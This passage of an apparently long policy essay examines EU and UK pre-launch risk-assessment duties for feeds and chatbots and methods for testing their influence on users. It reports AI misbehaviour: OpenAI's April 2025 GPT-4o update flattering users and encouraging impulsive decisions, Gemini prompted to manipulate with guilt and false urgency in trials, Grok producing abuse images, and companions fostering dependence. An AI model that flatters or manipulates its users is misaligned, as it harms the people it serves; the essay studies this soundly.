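A *short-video feed* that maximises viewing time falls under the presumption if the firm expects enough users. Whether the firm can rebut it depends heavily on the baseline. Kuaishou's new recommender raised time spent in one of its apps by 0.741% compared with the old recommender. For someone who watches two hours a day, that is about 53 seconds, well under the limit. Compared with a chronological feed, the difference would probably be much larger, since people whom researchers moved to chronological feeds in 2020 spent far less time on Facebook and Instagram. The law should therefore not let a firm use the previous version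 of its own system as the baseline.

Engineers may reward a *general chatbot* for correct code, for answers that people rate highly, and for bringing users back. The last two objectives are enough for the presumption to apply. The firm might rebut it for programming help and simple look-ups by showing that people get what they asked for and leave. It would struggle to rebut it for personal advice, because of the measured effects of flattery. The assessment would then concentrate on personal and political conversations, whether or not the chatbot had searched the web. This avoids the argument about "related systems", but the firm would still have to sort conversations into types, and people often move from one type to another.

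A *navigation app* shapes behaviour at scale as clearly as any system discussed here. Thousands of drivers turn left because the app suggests it. If its objective is a shorter journey, the test raises no presumption, and drivers have asked for that influence. But a test built around users does not account for people living on a quiet street that becomes a short cut, who did not ask for it. A regulator should be able to bring such an app under the duty on evidence of harm to others, much as the Commission can designate an AI model below the computing threshold. If the firm started routing drivers past restaurants that paid it, purchases would become part of the app's objective and the presumption would apply.

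A *spelling checker* is more likely than the navigation app to be caught at the first step. Engineers may well train it on how often people accept its corrections, which is a form of user approval, and it can easily have 5 million users. The firm should be able to rebut the presumption in a few pages by showing that the corrections change spelling but not meaning. If the firm added a feature that rewrote whole messages, this would no longer be enough, and it would have to show that the feature did not also change what people said.

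## Duties to assess before launch in EU and UK law

The two-step test is hypothetical, but the EU and the UK already require some firms to assess new features before launch. The firms do these assessments themselves and don't need anyone's permission to launch.

### What Article 34 requires

The EU duty is in Article 34 of the DSA, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022). It applies only to very large services, which must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that arise from the design of their service or from the way people use it. Article 34 groups these risks under four headings:

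- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of the child;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Much of this behaviour is lawful but has bad effects. A feed that makes teenagers sleep less comes under the fourth heading, and one of the DSA's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the binding text) mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions.

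The firm must then consider how its own choices affect each risk. The choices listed in Article 34 are its recommender systems and other algorithms, content moderation, terms of service and their enforcement, selection of advertisements, and use of data. The firm must also examine deliberate abuse, such as networks of fake accounts, and differences between countries and languages.

The law is much less specific about method. The DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* calls the concept of systemic risk elusive and says the list leaves significant room for interpretation. Article 34 sets no baseline, sample size or minimum trial length. A firm could submit an assessment of its feed without running any experiments, though the Commission might dispute that this was diligent.

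A firm's first assessment is due four months after the Commission notifies it that it has been designated, and later ones are due at least once a year. An independent auditor checks the firm's compliance annually. The firm sends its risk report to the Commission and its national regulator when the report is complete. It must publish the report within three months of receiving the audit, but may remove confidential material. The first very large services had to assess their risks by the end of August 2023, but the reports were not public until November 2024.

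### Who decides that a new function is critical

Annual assessments alone would not suit software that changes every week, so Article 34 also requires a firm to carry out an assessment before it deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on its systemic risks.

The DSA doesn't define "critical", and the firm makes the first judgement. The Commission can disagree afterwards, and the EU courts can overrule the Commission. The clause turns a product launch into what PPC Land's *systemic risk* calls "a regulatory event" only if the firm agrees that its launch qualifies. A firm that considers a function harmless has no assessment to file, so the regulator may first learn of the function from news coverage.

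The meaning of "functionalities" is also uncertain. A button that pays people to watch videos is plainly a new function. If engineers retrain a feed with a stronger method, users see the same screen, but the feed may have learned to steer them. A narrow reading would leave that change to the next annual assessment, but it would be more sensible to count it as a new functionality, because Article 34 requires firms to examine their algorithms and the effect on users matters more than the app's appearance. The Commission has not yet settled the point in a decision.

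There will be more such cases once ChatGPT's DSA duties begin. OpenAI released a stronger version of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026, before the chatbot's designation under the DSA. If the company made a comparable change next year, it would have to decide whether storing more information about each user has a critical impact on well-being or elections, and whether the DSA covers that part of the chatbot.

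Article 35 also requires reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation, so a firm that found a serious risk and launched without safeguards could break the law even if its assessment was excellent. Before adopting a decision to fine a firm, the Commission normally issues preliminary findings, lets the firm see the file and reply, and consults the board of national regulators. The fine can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, as the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out in a case about scam advertisements. In urgent cases, the Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures if there is an apparent breach and users risk serious damage.

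### TikTok Lite

TikTok Lite is still the clearest test of the pre-launch duty. In spring 2024 TikTok launched this smaller version of its app in France and Spain, with a programme that gave adults points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or coins to tip creators.

On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce its risk assessment for the new app. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings, saying it suspected that TikTok had launched the programme without first diligently assessing its risks, particularly the risk of addiction among children. It also announced that it intended to use interim measures to suspend the programme. TikTok replied that the rewards were only for adults and that it limited how much daily video-watching could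 earn points. It nevertheless suspended the programme on 24 April.

The case ended on 5 August, 105 days after it began, when the Commission made TikTok's commitments legally binding. TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal.

This was quick by the standards of EU enforcement, partly because the programme was new, existed in two countries and was easy to remove without changing the main app. TikTok was also openly paying people to watch, so nobody had to infer the objective from training code. A change to the main feed's ranking would be much harder to suspend because it has no separate switch that users or regulators can see.

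The settlement also left the law unclear, because the Commission never formally found a breach and so did not have to explain what makes a function critical or what an adequate assessment of the rewards would have contained. The commitments bind only TikTok. In February 2026 the Commission opened a case against the clothing retailer Shein that also concerns reward schemes and their possible addictive effects, according to Pingen (2025), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

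### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give it a photograph of a real person and ask it to produce an image of that person undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children that Grok generated and users spread on X.

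The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026 into whether X properly identified and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service. It is also examining whether X carried out and submitted a separate assessment before deploying functions that significantly affected the service's risks. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026.

X has published three annual reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and three variants of Grok, and concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", so X should have assessed it. The meaning of "related system" will also help determine how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers. If a firm may decide for itself that a chatbot lies outside the service it has to assess, it never considers whether the chatbot's new functions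 are critical.

Vergnolle wants the Commission to set clear limits on what platforms can leave out of their risk assessments. That seems right, and Grok is an unusually easy case to start with because the images are illegal, Article 34 lists the risk, and no holdout group is needed to recognise the harm. Each of these points would be harder to settle for a chatbot that slowly makes some users dependent.

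The Grok case also shows how a failed assessment creates demand for a direct prohibition. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. But to enforce Article 34 against X, the Commission has to show that the firm assessed or mitigated the risk badly, whereas under a ban it needs to show only what the tool does.

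### The UK duty before a significant change

The pre-launch duty in the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 is broader than the EU's in some respects and narrower in others. Before making "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation", a provider must carry out a further assessment of what that change would do. The duty applies to search services and services where users share content with one another, regardless of size, if they have sufficient links to the UK.

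"Significant" sounds like a lower threshold than "critical", and a retrained recommender would fit more readily under "any aspect" of design or operation than under the EU's "functionalities". Here too the provider makes the first judgement. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, publishes guidance on what counts as significant and can investigate if it disagrees. It also advises providers to review their assessments at least once a year.

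The range of harms is narrower than under the DSA. A UK provider assesses the risk that people will encounter illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, content that is harmful to them. If the short-video app described earlier wanted to introduce autoplay, its provider would have to examine whether the feature would lead a fourteen-year-old to more clips that encourage eating disorders, since the Act treats such clips as harmful to children. The Act requires providers to consider features that affect how much children use a service, and gives automatic play as an example. But if autoplay kept the same child awake with harmless football clips, the lost sleep would fall largely outside the assessment, whereas under the DSA it would be a possible harm to well-being.

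Like the DSA, the UK Act fits chatbots poorly. A chatbot that searches the web can count as a search service, and one that lets users share their own bots can count as a service for user content. A companion app that only offers private conversations with a chatbot may be neither. In February 2026, after the outcry over Grok, the government announced that it would bring all chatbot providers under the Act's illegal content duties. However, illegal content is a small part of the problem with companions. The plan would require a firm to consider whether its chatbot might help someone obtain weapons, for example, but not whether the chatbot's affectionate manner makes users lonelier.

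Ofcom opened its own investigation of X over the Grok images in January 2026, partly to determine whether X had reassessed its risks before significantly changing the service. Two regulators have therefore been applying similar duties to the same events.

### Harmful manipulation in the EU code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce their systemic risks. The developer may be a different firm from the one that runs the chatbot. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but developers who do not sign must still meet them in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

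The code requires signatories to examine four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and *harmful manipulation*. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The code places particular emphasis on long conversations and on influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

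A signatory deals with the risk in four steps.

1. *Identify.* Manipulation is on the compulsory list, so the developer cannot leave it out. The developer describes how the harm could come about, such as a campaign that uses the model to talk to millions of voters. It must also look for systemic risks that are not on the list, and emotional dependence might be one.
2. *Analyse.* The developer gathers existing research, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
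3. *Set acceptance criteria.* The developer defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what the model can do, and explains which of them it considers acceptable. It does this in advance and leaves a safety margin.
4. *Decide.* If the risk is acceptable, the developer may proceed. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again, restricts the release, or does not release the model.

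A developer could base its tiers on the size of a persuasive effect. Suppose it accepts a model without further safeguards if a ten-minute conversation moves political opinions by less than 12 points on a 100-point scale. Tests find an effect of 11 points, with a margin of error of 2. The estimate is under the limit, but the true effect could be as high as 13, so a developer that took the safety margin seriously would not accept the model without further safeguards. The most persuasive combination in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, at about 16 points, would exceed the limit.

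The figure of 12 is invented, and the code does not supply a real one. There is no agreed scale for judging how much persuasion is too much. Persuasive ability is also an awkward basis for the decision, because the skill that could mislead voters also lets a chatbot talk people out of conspiracy theories. The tests have to show how persuasive the model is, whether it will deceive people, and what stops a customer from using it to deceive them.

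Even so, the code is stricter than Article 34 in one important way, because step four requires a developer to state in advance what result would prevent a release. Article 34 requires a firm only to assess and mitigate risks. The weakness of the code is that the developer chooses the criterion, runs most of the tests and judges the result. The developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, sometimes with a short extension, and does not wait for a reply. It publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

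The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission can restrict the availability of a general-purpose model or have the developer withdraw it. These rules offer little help with a short-video feed, which is not a general-purpose model.

### Two proposals to regulate design directly

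An assessment duty lets a firm argue from its own evidence that a feature is safe enough, whereas a design rule removes that argument for the features it covers. The Commission proposed two laws with design rules in 2026, the KIDS Act on 17 September and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. Parliament and the member states' governments can still change or reject both. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), they would be the first EU laws to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions.

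#### The KIDS Act

The draft KIDS Act has more than 40 articles and contains an extensive list of design requirements, as Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. Press coverage concentrated on the minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account independently, which Dreyer describes as a very small part of the draft.

Article 9 would forbid social media and video platforms to use designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Examples include autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that draw minors back to the service, and rewards for posting (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). Many of these measures already appear in Commission guidelines from 2025, which are not binding. The duties would apply to every user unless the provider had established that the user was over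 18.

Once the firm behind the short-video app was large enough, the DSA would require it to find out how autoplay affects minors and to take proportionate measures. If a careful trial showed no loss of sleep, the firm could keep autoplay. The KIDS Act would require it to give minors meaningful breaks from the first day, whatever the trial showed. This rule is cheaper to enforce and doesn't depend on the firm's honesty, but it relies on the legislature being right about autoplay's effects.

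Companions are harder to regulate this way because no single feature makes a chatbot a companion. In May 2026, the European Parliament's research service noted that the EU had no specific legal framework for companions (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026). Article 14 of the KIDS Act would provide one for companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers would have to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations except for safety. They would also have to assess risks before deployment and monitor them afterwards.

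Article 14 therefore combines a design rule with an assessment duty, and the design rule depends on the assessment. A provider can see whether its app has autoplay, but it has to study users to tell whether a chatbot is likely to create dependency. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. Each message looks harmless, but the dependency may develop over months. The same design might also affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. A court might find a ban on anything likely to create dependency too vague, as Judge Biedscheid found New Mexico's proposals for Meta's algorithm.

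The rule on memory is clear, but the evidence for it is mixed. Kirk and colleagues found that memory made little difference to attachment among the adults they studied, while Jain and colleagues found that it made several models more agreeable. The draft makes an exception for safety because a chatbot that kept no record of a child's suicidal thoughts overnight could miss the danger the next morning. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly address how firms train their models, although training for approval is one way a chatbot becomes agreeable and human-like.

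Micro and small enterprises would have to assess a companion before deployment but would be exempt from monitoring it afterwards. This is an odd way to lighten their burden, because dependency takes time to appear and data from after launch would probably be more informative than anything a small firm could learn beforehand.

#### The Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law, would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty specific duties for digital services, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). One reason for the change of legal form is that the Commission wants to enforce some of the rules itself, which it can do only if they apply directly.

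Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise to "materially distort" their economic behaviour. The DSA has similar wording, but only for platforms and with large exceptions. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface, including a small shop or a new companion app with fewer than 45 million users. An annex would list designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to it without a new law.

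"Economic behaviour" may cover the use of a free video feed. In its 2021 guidance on the existing directive, the Commission treats the decision to keep scrolling as a decision of the relevant kind, since the service sells the user's attention. If that reading carries over, a feed could breach consumer law by distorting how long people watch, even if they never buy anything.

A prohibition like Article 10 does not require a report before launch. The trader must make sure the interface complies from the first day, and a careful trader would test it, but nobody outside the firm would see the results unless an authority investigated. The Commission could fine firms up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force, a short period according to the blog, given how many interfaces firms would have to redesign.

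Under the existing consumer law directive, courts or authorities can also prohibit an unfair practice that is about to begin, without proof that anyone has lost anything. If the final regulation keeps this power, an authority that learned of a manipulative design in time could block it before release. Without a duty on firms to file assessments, however, the authority would usually depend on a leak, a trial in another country or the firm's own publicity to find out.

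### The five sets of rules compared

None of the three sets of rules in force requires a firm to wait for approval before launch. Only the firm itself, or an authority that has learned of a problem, can stop a launch.

| Rules | Trigger | Timing | Content | Publication | Power to stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 34 (in force) | Designation as a very large service; a new function likely to have a critical impact | Four months after notification, then yearly; before the function is deployed | Four groups of systemic risk, including well-being, and the design factors behind them | After the yearly audit, with confidential parts removed | No approval; the Commission can order urgent interim measures |
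| UK Online Safety Act (in force) | A significant change to a covered service's design or operation | Before the change | Illegal content and content harmful to children | Summaries from the largest services | No approval; Ofcom can act on breaches and ask a court to restrict the service |
| AI Act and code of practice (Act in force, code voluntary) | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Before release, with updates afterwards | Harmful manipulation and other systemic risks, judged against the developer's own criteria | A summary, where necessary | Signatories agree not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
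| KIDS Act (proposal) | A companion or general chatbot that minors can use; separate design rules for social media and video platforms | For chatbots, before deployment, then monitoring, except by small firms | Emotional dependency and use of memory; compulsive use of platforms | None reported | Authorities would use their DSA and AI Act powers |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | Any trader's online interface | Compliance from the first day, with no report under Article 10 | Deceptive, manipulative or distorting design | None under Article 10 | Authorities might be able to prohibit an imminent practice, as they can now |

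## Testing a system's influence before release

The EU and UK laws leave the choice of test largely to the firm. The firm could study the system's objective, simulate users with software, pay volunteers to try the product, or release it to a small share of real users. Each method is more realistic than the one before, and the last two can expose people to the harm the firm is looking for.

### Inspecting the objective

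An assessor can start before anyone has used the system. The firm hands over the reward signals, their weights, the sources of its training data and the metrics managers will use to decide whether to launch. The assessor then works out what behaviour would raise the score and whether any of it could hurt users. If engineers reward a companion chatbot whenever the user writes back within ten minutes, a message that makes the user feel guilty about leaving could score as well as an interesting question.

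This method takes little work and puts nobody at risk, but it produces only a list of suspected effects, without estimating how large each would be. It also becomes harder when engineers combine many signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT on several at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. An assessor who saw user approval on that list could predict some flattery, but not whether the other signals would limit it. The company could train a second version without the suspect signal, but it would need conversations to compare the two.

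### Simulated users

Testers can use language models to simulate users in thousands of conversations with a chatbot, including people in distress whom no researcher would recruit, and measure how often the chatbot does something worrying. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, looked for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. They used a language model to count the cues and checked its results against human judgements of 499 replies.

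Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind found more manipulative cues in simulated conversations than in real ones. They think this is probably because real and simulated users behave differently. Simulations can therefore give a wrong estimate of how often a chatbot misbehaves. They are even less informative about the effect on people, since a language model reporting a change of mind is poor evidence that a person would have changed theirs. Simulated users also have only the weaknesses their designers thought of. Williams and colleagues, for example, made 2% of theirs susceptible. A firm learns much more from a simulation that reveals bad behaviour, which it can then fix or investigate, than from one that reveals none.

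Short simulations can also miss problems that appear only in long conversations, which can wear down a model's safety training, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay adds that developers cannot foresee everything users will do. It cites the car industry, where manufacturers must allow for "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even if the contract forbids it. The equivalent for an AI companion would be to simulate a user who talks to it all night, even if its terms of service advise against it.

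### Laboratory trials

To find out whether an attempt at influence works, testers need human participants. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investment and health. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either discussed the subject with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read cards with one-sided arguments, and rated their opinion again. One version of the chatbot had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. Participants could then act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

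Gemini 3 Pro had the greatest advantage over the cards on investment and the least on health, so a good result on one subject doesn't reliably predict the result on another. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On public policy, the version told to manipulate used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version, yet the two were about equally effective at changing opinions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in opinion. A test that only counted manipulative tactics would therefore measure influence poorly, although a firm may want to remove such tactics even when they don't work.

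The results also depend on the baseline. The cards were one-sided, so the experiments measured how much more persuasive a chatbot is than one-sided written material. The health cards, which imitated reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the chatbot did worse on health. A firm could make its chatbot seem less influential by comparing it with very persuasive cards.

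Some trials measure what people do with real money. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in their last experiment that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. They also let human experts practise against the AI that had beaten them. After this practice, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length, but not the unrestricted version. Testers should therefore use the version the firm intends to release, because a slower one could look much less persuasive.

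A laboratory trial also gives people a conversation they might never have at home. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

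Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into persuasive conversations. This argument is strongest for an assistant that waits for the user to raise a subject, since a feed selects subjects for its users and a companion chatbot may bring them up. An assessor therefore needs to know how often the product leads people to a sensitive subject, as well as how it influences them once they are there.

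### Staged release

The most realistic test is a gradual release, because the people in it use the product for their own reasons and nobody pays them to focus on it. The firm releases the feature to 1% of users, then to 5%, and finally to everyone except a holdout group. At each stage it can compare late-night use between people with and without the feature, or survey them about loneliness and failed attempts to stop using the product.

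Testing a system's influence before release can fail if the firm measures the wrong thing, stops too early or overrules warnings. OpenAI has described a case in which its tests measured the wrong things and its managers overruled a warning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's engineers developed several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

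The combined model did well in most offline tests, which run without real users. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but nobody had specifically asked the testers to look for it, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of a few testers' impressions, but chose to launch it.

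OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

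A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test OpenAI ran measured usage, preferences between answers, and thumbs-up ratings, which were also the new training reward. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well on all three, and more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. A much smaller test might have caught the problem, in which OpenAI gave both versions a few hundred messages from users who were clearly in the wrong and counted how often each version agreed.

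The speed of the release mattered as well. Two days of monitoring revealed a fault that the earlier tests had missed, but by then everyone had the update. If OpenAI had stopped at 5% of users for a week, it might have found it while exposing far fewer people.

OpenAI announced changes to its release process on 2 May. It would add tests for flattery and treat problems with personality, deception, reliability or invented facts as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned an extra trial phase with volunteer users before some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

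These changes address the mistake, but OpenAI still judges its own results. The Knight essay cites research by the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger on how company routines can filter out the information about risk that regulation is meant to uncover. The people who made the decision on GPT-4o heard the testers' doubts but gave more weight to favourable numbers. An outside assessor with access to those doubts might have weighed them differently.

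### How many people a test needs

Even with the right measure, a firm can miss an effect if it tests too few people. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% *power*, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 16/d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 16 comes from the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages, which has a standard error of √(2/n). To satisfy both conditions, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, made up of 1.96 for the false alarm limit and 0.84 for the power. Solving d = 2.8√(2/n) gives n = 15.7/d².

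| Effect (SD) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.36 (Kalla's single open conversation) | about 120 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 |
| 0.034 (Kalla's eight weeks of quiet persuasion) | about 13,800 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 |

Halving the size of the effect a trial must detect quadruples the number of people it needs. If Kalla's three groups were of equal size, each had about 1,050 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.12. The experiment is therefore good evidence that quiet persuasion had no large effect, but it was too small to reliably measure an effect of 0.034. Measuring people before the trial as well as after it reduces the number needed. If the two measurements have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier one cuts the required sample by about half.

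A trial needs many more users when only a few are vulnerable. Suppose 1% of users are vulnerable and the feature has an effect of 0.02 SD on them. If the firm can identify these users before the trial, it needs 40,000 of them in each group, drawn from about 4 million users per group. If it cannot, and the feature does not affect anyone else, the average effect across all users is only 0.0002 SD, and the firm would need 400 million people in each group.

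A larger effect on the same 1% is much easier to detect. If the effect is 0.5 SD, the firm needs 64 vulnerable people in each group, which means screening 6,400 users per group. If it cannot identify them, it needs 640,000 users per group. Identifying vulnerable users in advance reduces the sample a hundredfold in both examples, but it also reduces their privacy somewhat.

### When users influence one another

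A feature can also affect people who do not have it. For example, a feed that rewards angry posts can make people angrier across the whole platform. Statisticians call this *interference*, and it distorts a trial's results no matter how many people take part.

Suppose a feature encourages people to message each other. If everyone has it, each person spends ten extra minutes a day on the app, six because of the feature itself and four because friends send more messages. If the firm instead tests it on a random half of users, everyone receives half as many extra messages, so people with the feature spend eight extra minutes and people without it spend two. The firm measures a difference of six minutes, although a full release would add ten. Adding participants would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to ten.

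Interference can also exaggerate an effect. If 1% of concert-goers have an agent that buys tickets the moment they go on sale, they will get better seats than people in the holdout group, partly by taking seats those people would otherwise have bought. Once everybody has the agent, seats are no better on average than before.

A firm can reduce interference by randomising whole schools or towns, whose members deal mostly with one another. This requires more people because members of the same group tend to be alike. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. For towns with 1,000 users and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 11, so 40,000 people in each arm of the trial become about 440,000. Some interference remains because friendships cross town boundaries, particularly online.

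A chatbot may harm people who do not use it. If its flattery makes a user less willing to apologise to a friend after a quarrel, the friend is affected but is in neither group. To detect this harm, the firm would have to ask participants about the people around them or, with permission, ask those people directly.

### Harm that takes months

The KIDS Act's proposed rule on emotional dependence covers a harm that a short test may miss. If dependence grows by 0.01 SD a week compared with a control group, the effect after four weeks is 0.04 SD, and the provider needs 10,000 people in each group to detect it. After 26 weeks the effect is 0.26 SD, and fewer than 250 people in each group are enough. If the effect appears only in the third month, a four-week trial will not detect it, however many people take part.

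Longer trials have problems of their own. Participants drop out, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. A provider that updates its companion every month would be testing six versions in half a year. It is also difficult to justify assigning children to a companion for months to see whether they become dependent, since they are the group that the rule would protect.

Providers will therefore look for early signs. Roeingh suggests some, such as a companion acting upset when a child leaves, presenting itself as irreplaceable or drawing the child away from other people. A tester could count such messages in simulated conversations before any child uses the product. But the count may be a poor measure of their effect, as Akbulut and colleagues found for manipulative cues, and a companion that never sends these messages might still create dependence by always being available.

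Changes in users may be better early signs of dependence. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, some participants came to want a chatbot more while liking it less within four weeks. A provider could test for this pattern in adults and keep a holdout group for a year to see whether it predicts later dependence. The first providers to rely on this sign would do so before anyone knew how well it works, and their assessments should say so plainly.

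### How AI companies test for manipulation and reliance

In April 2025, the month of its flattering update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework, which governs its tests for severe dangers. The company said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In September, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own safety framework.

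Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. The definition contains no number, and Google calls it exploratory. The company also sets alert thresholds, which should give a warning before a model reaches this one.

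Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It reassesses later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if the improvement could undermine the earlier conclusion. A change like OpenAI's April 2025 update might not trigger a reassessment, since a model can become more flattering without becoming more capable. The threshold also concerns misuse by others, rather than a firm's own efforts to keep users talking. Google has other safety practices for less severe risks.

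Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested Gemini 3 Pro against the manipulation threshold. Google used simulated conversations and a trial with 610 people in the UK. The model used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour. Outside testers sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and damage to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold and was well below the alert level.

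The trial compared 421 people who talked to a chatbot with 189 who did not, so it can rule out only fairly large differences. For a continuous measure, it has 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.25 SD. That may be adequate for a threshold meant to catch severe harm, but for a product with hundreds of millions of users, it would miss most of the small effects that Kommerskollegium worries about. Google has kept the manipulation assessment in later releases, including in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), with external testing.

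Tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on a chatbot for support, are newer. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, its release checks did not yet include its research on the subject. In October 2025 the company said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, and its system cards, the safety reports published with new models, now give scores for it. These scores show how often a model's replies to difficult messages comply with OpenAI's policy, for example by encouraging a lonely user to see friends. OpenAI would have to study users to learn whether they become less reliant.

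The 2026 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that tests before release predict real use poorly. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) similarly cautions that behaviour in the controlled setting of Google DeepMind's human studies does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Kalla's experiment gives an idea of how large the gap can be, since a single arranged conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of more natural use.

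### The ethics of testing for harm

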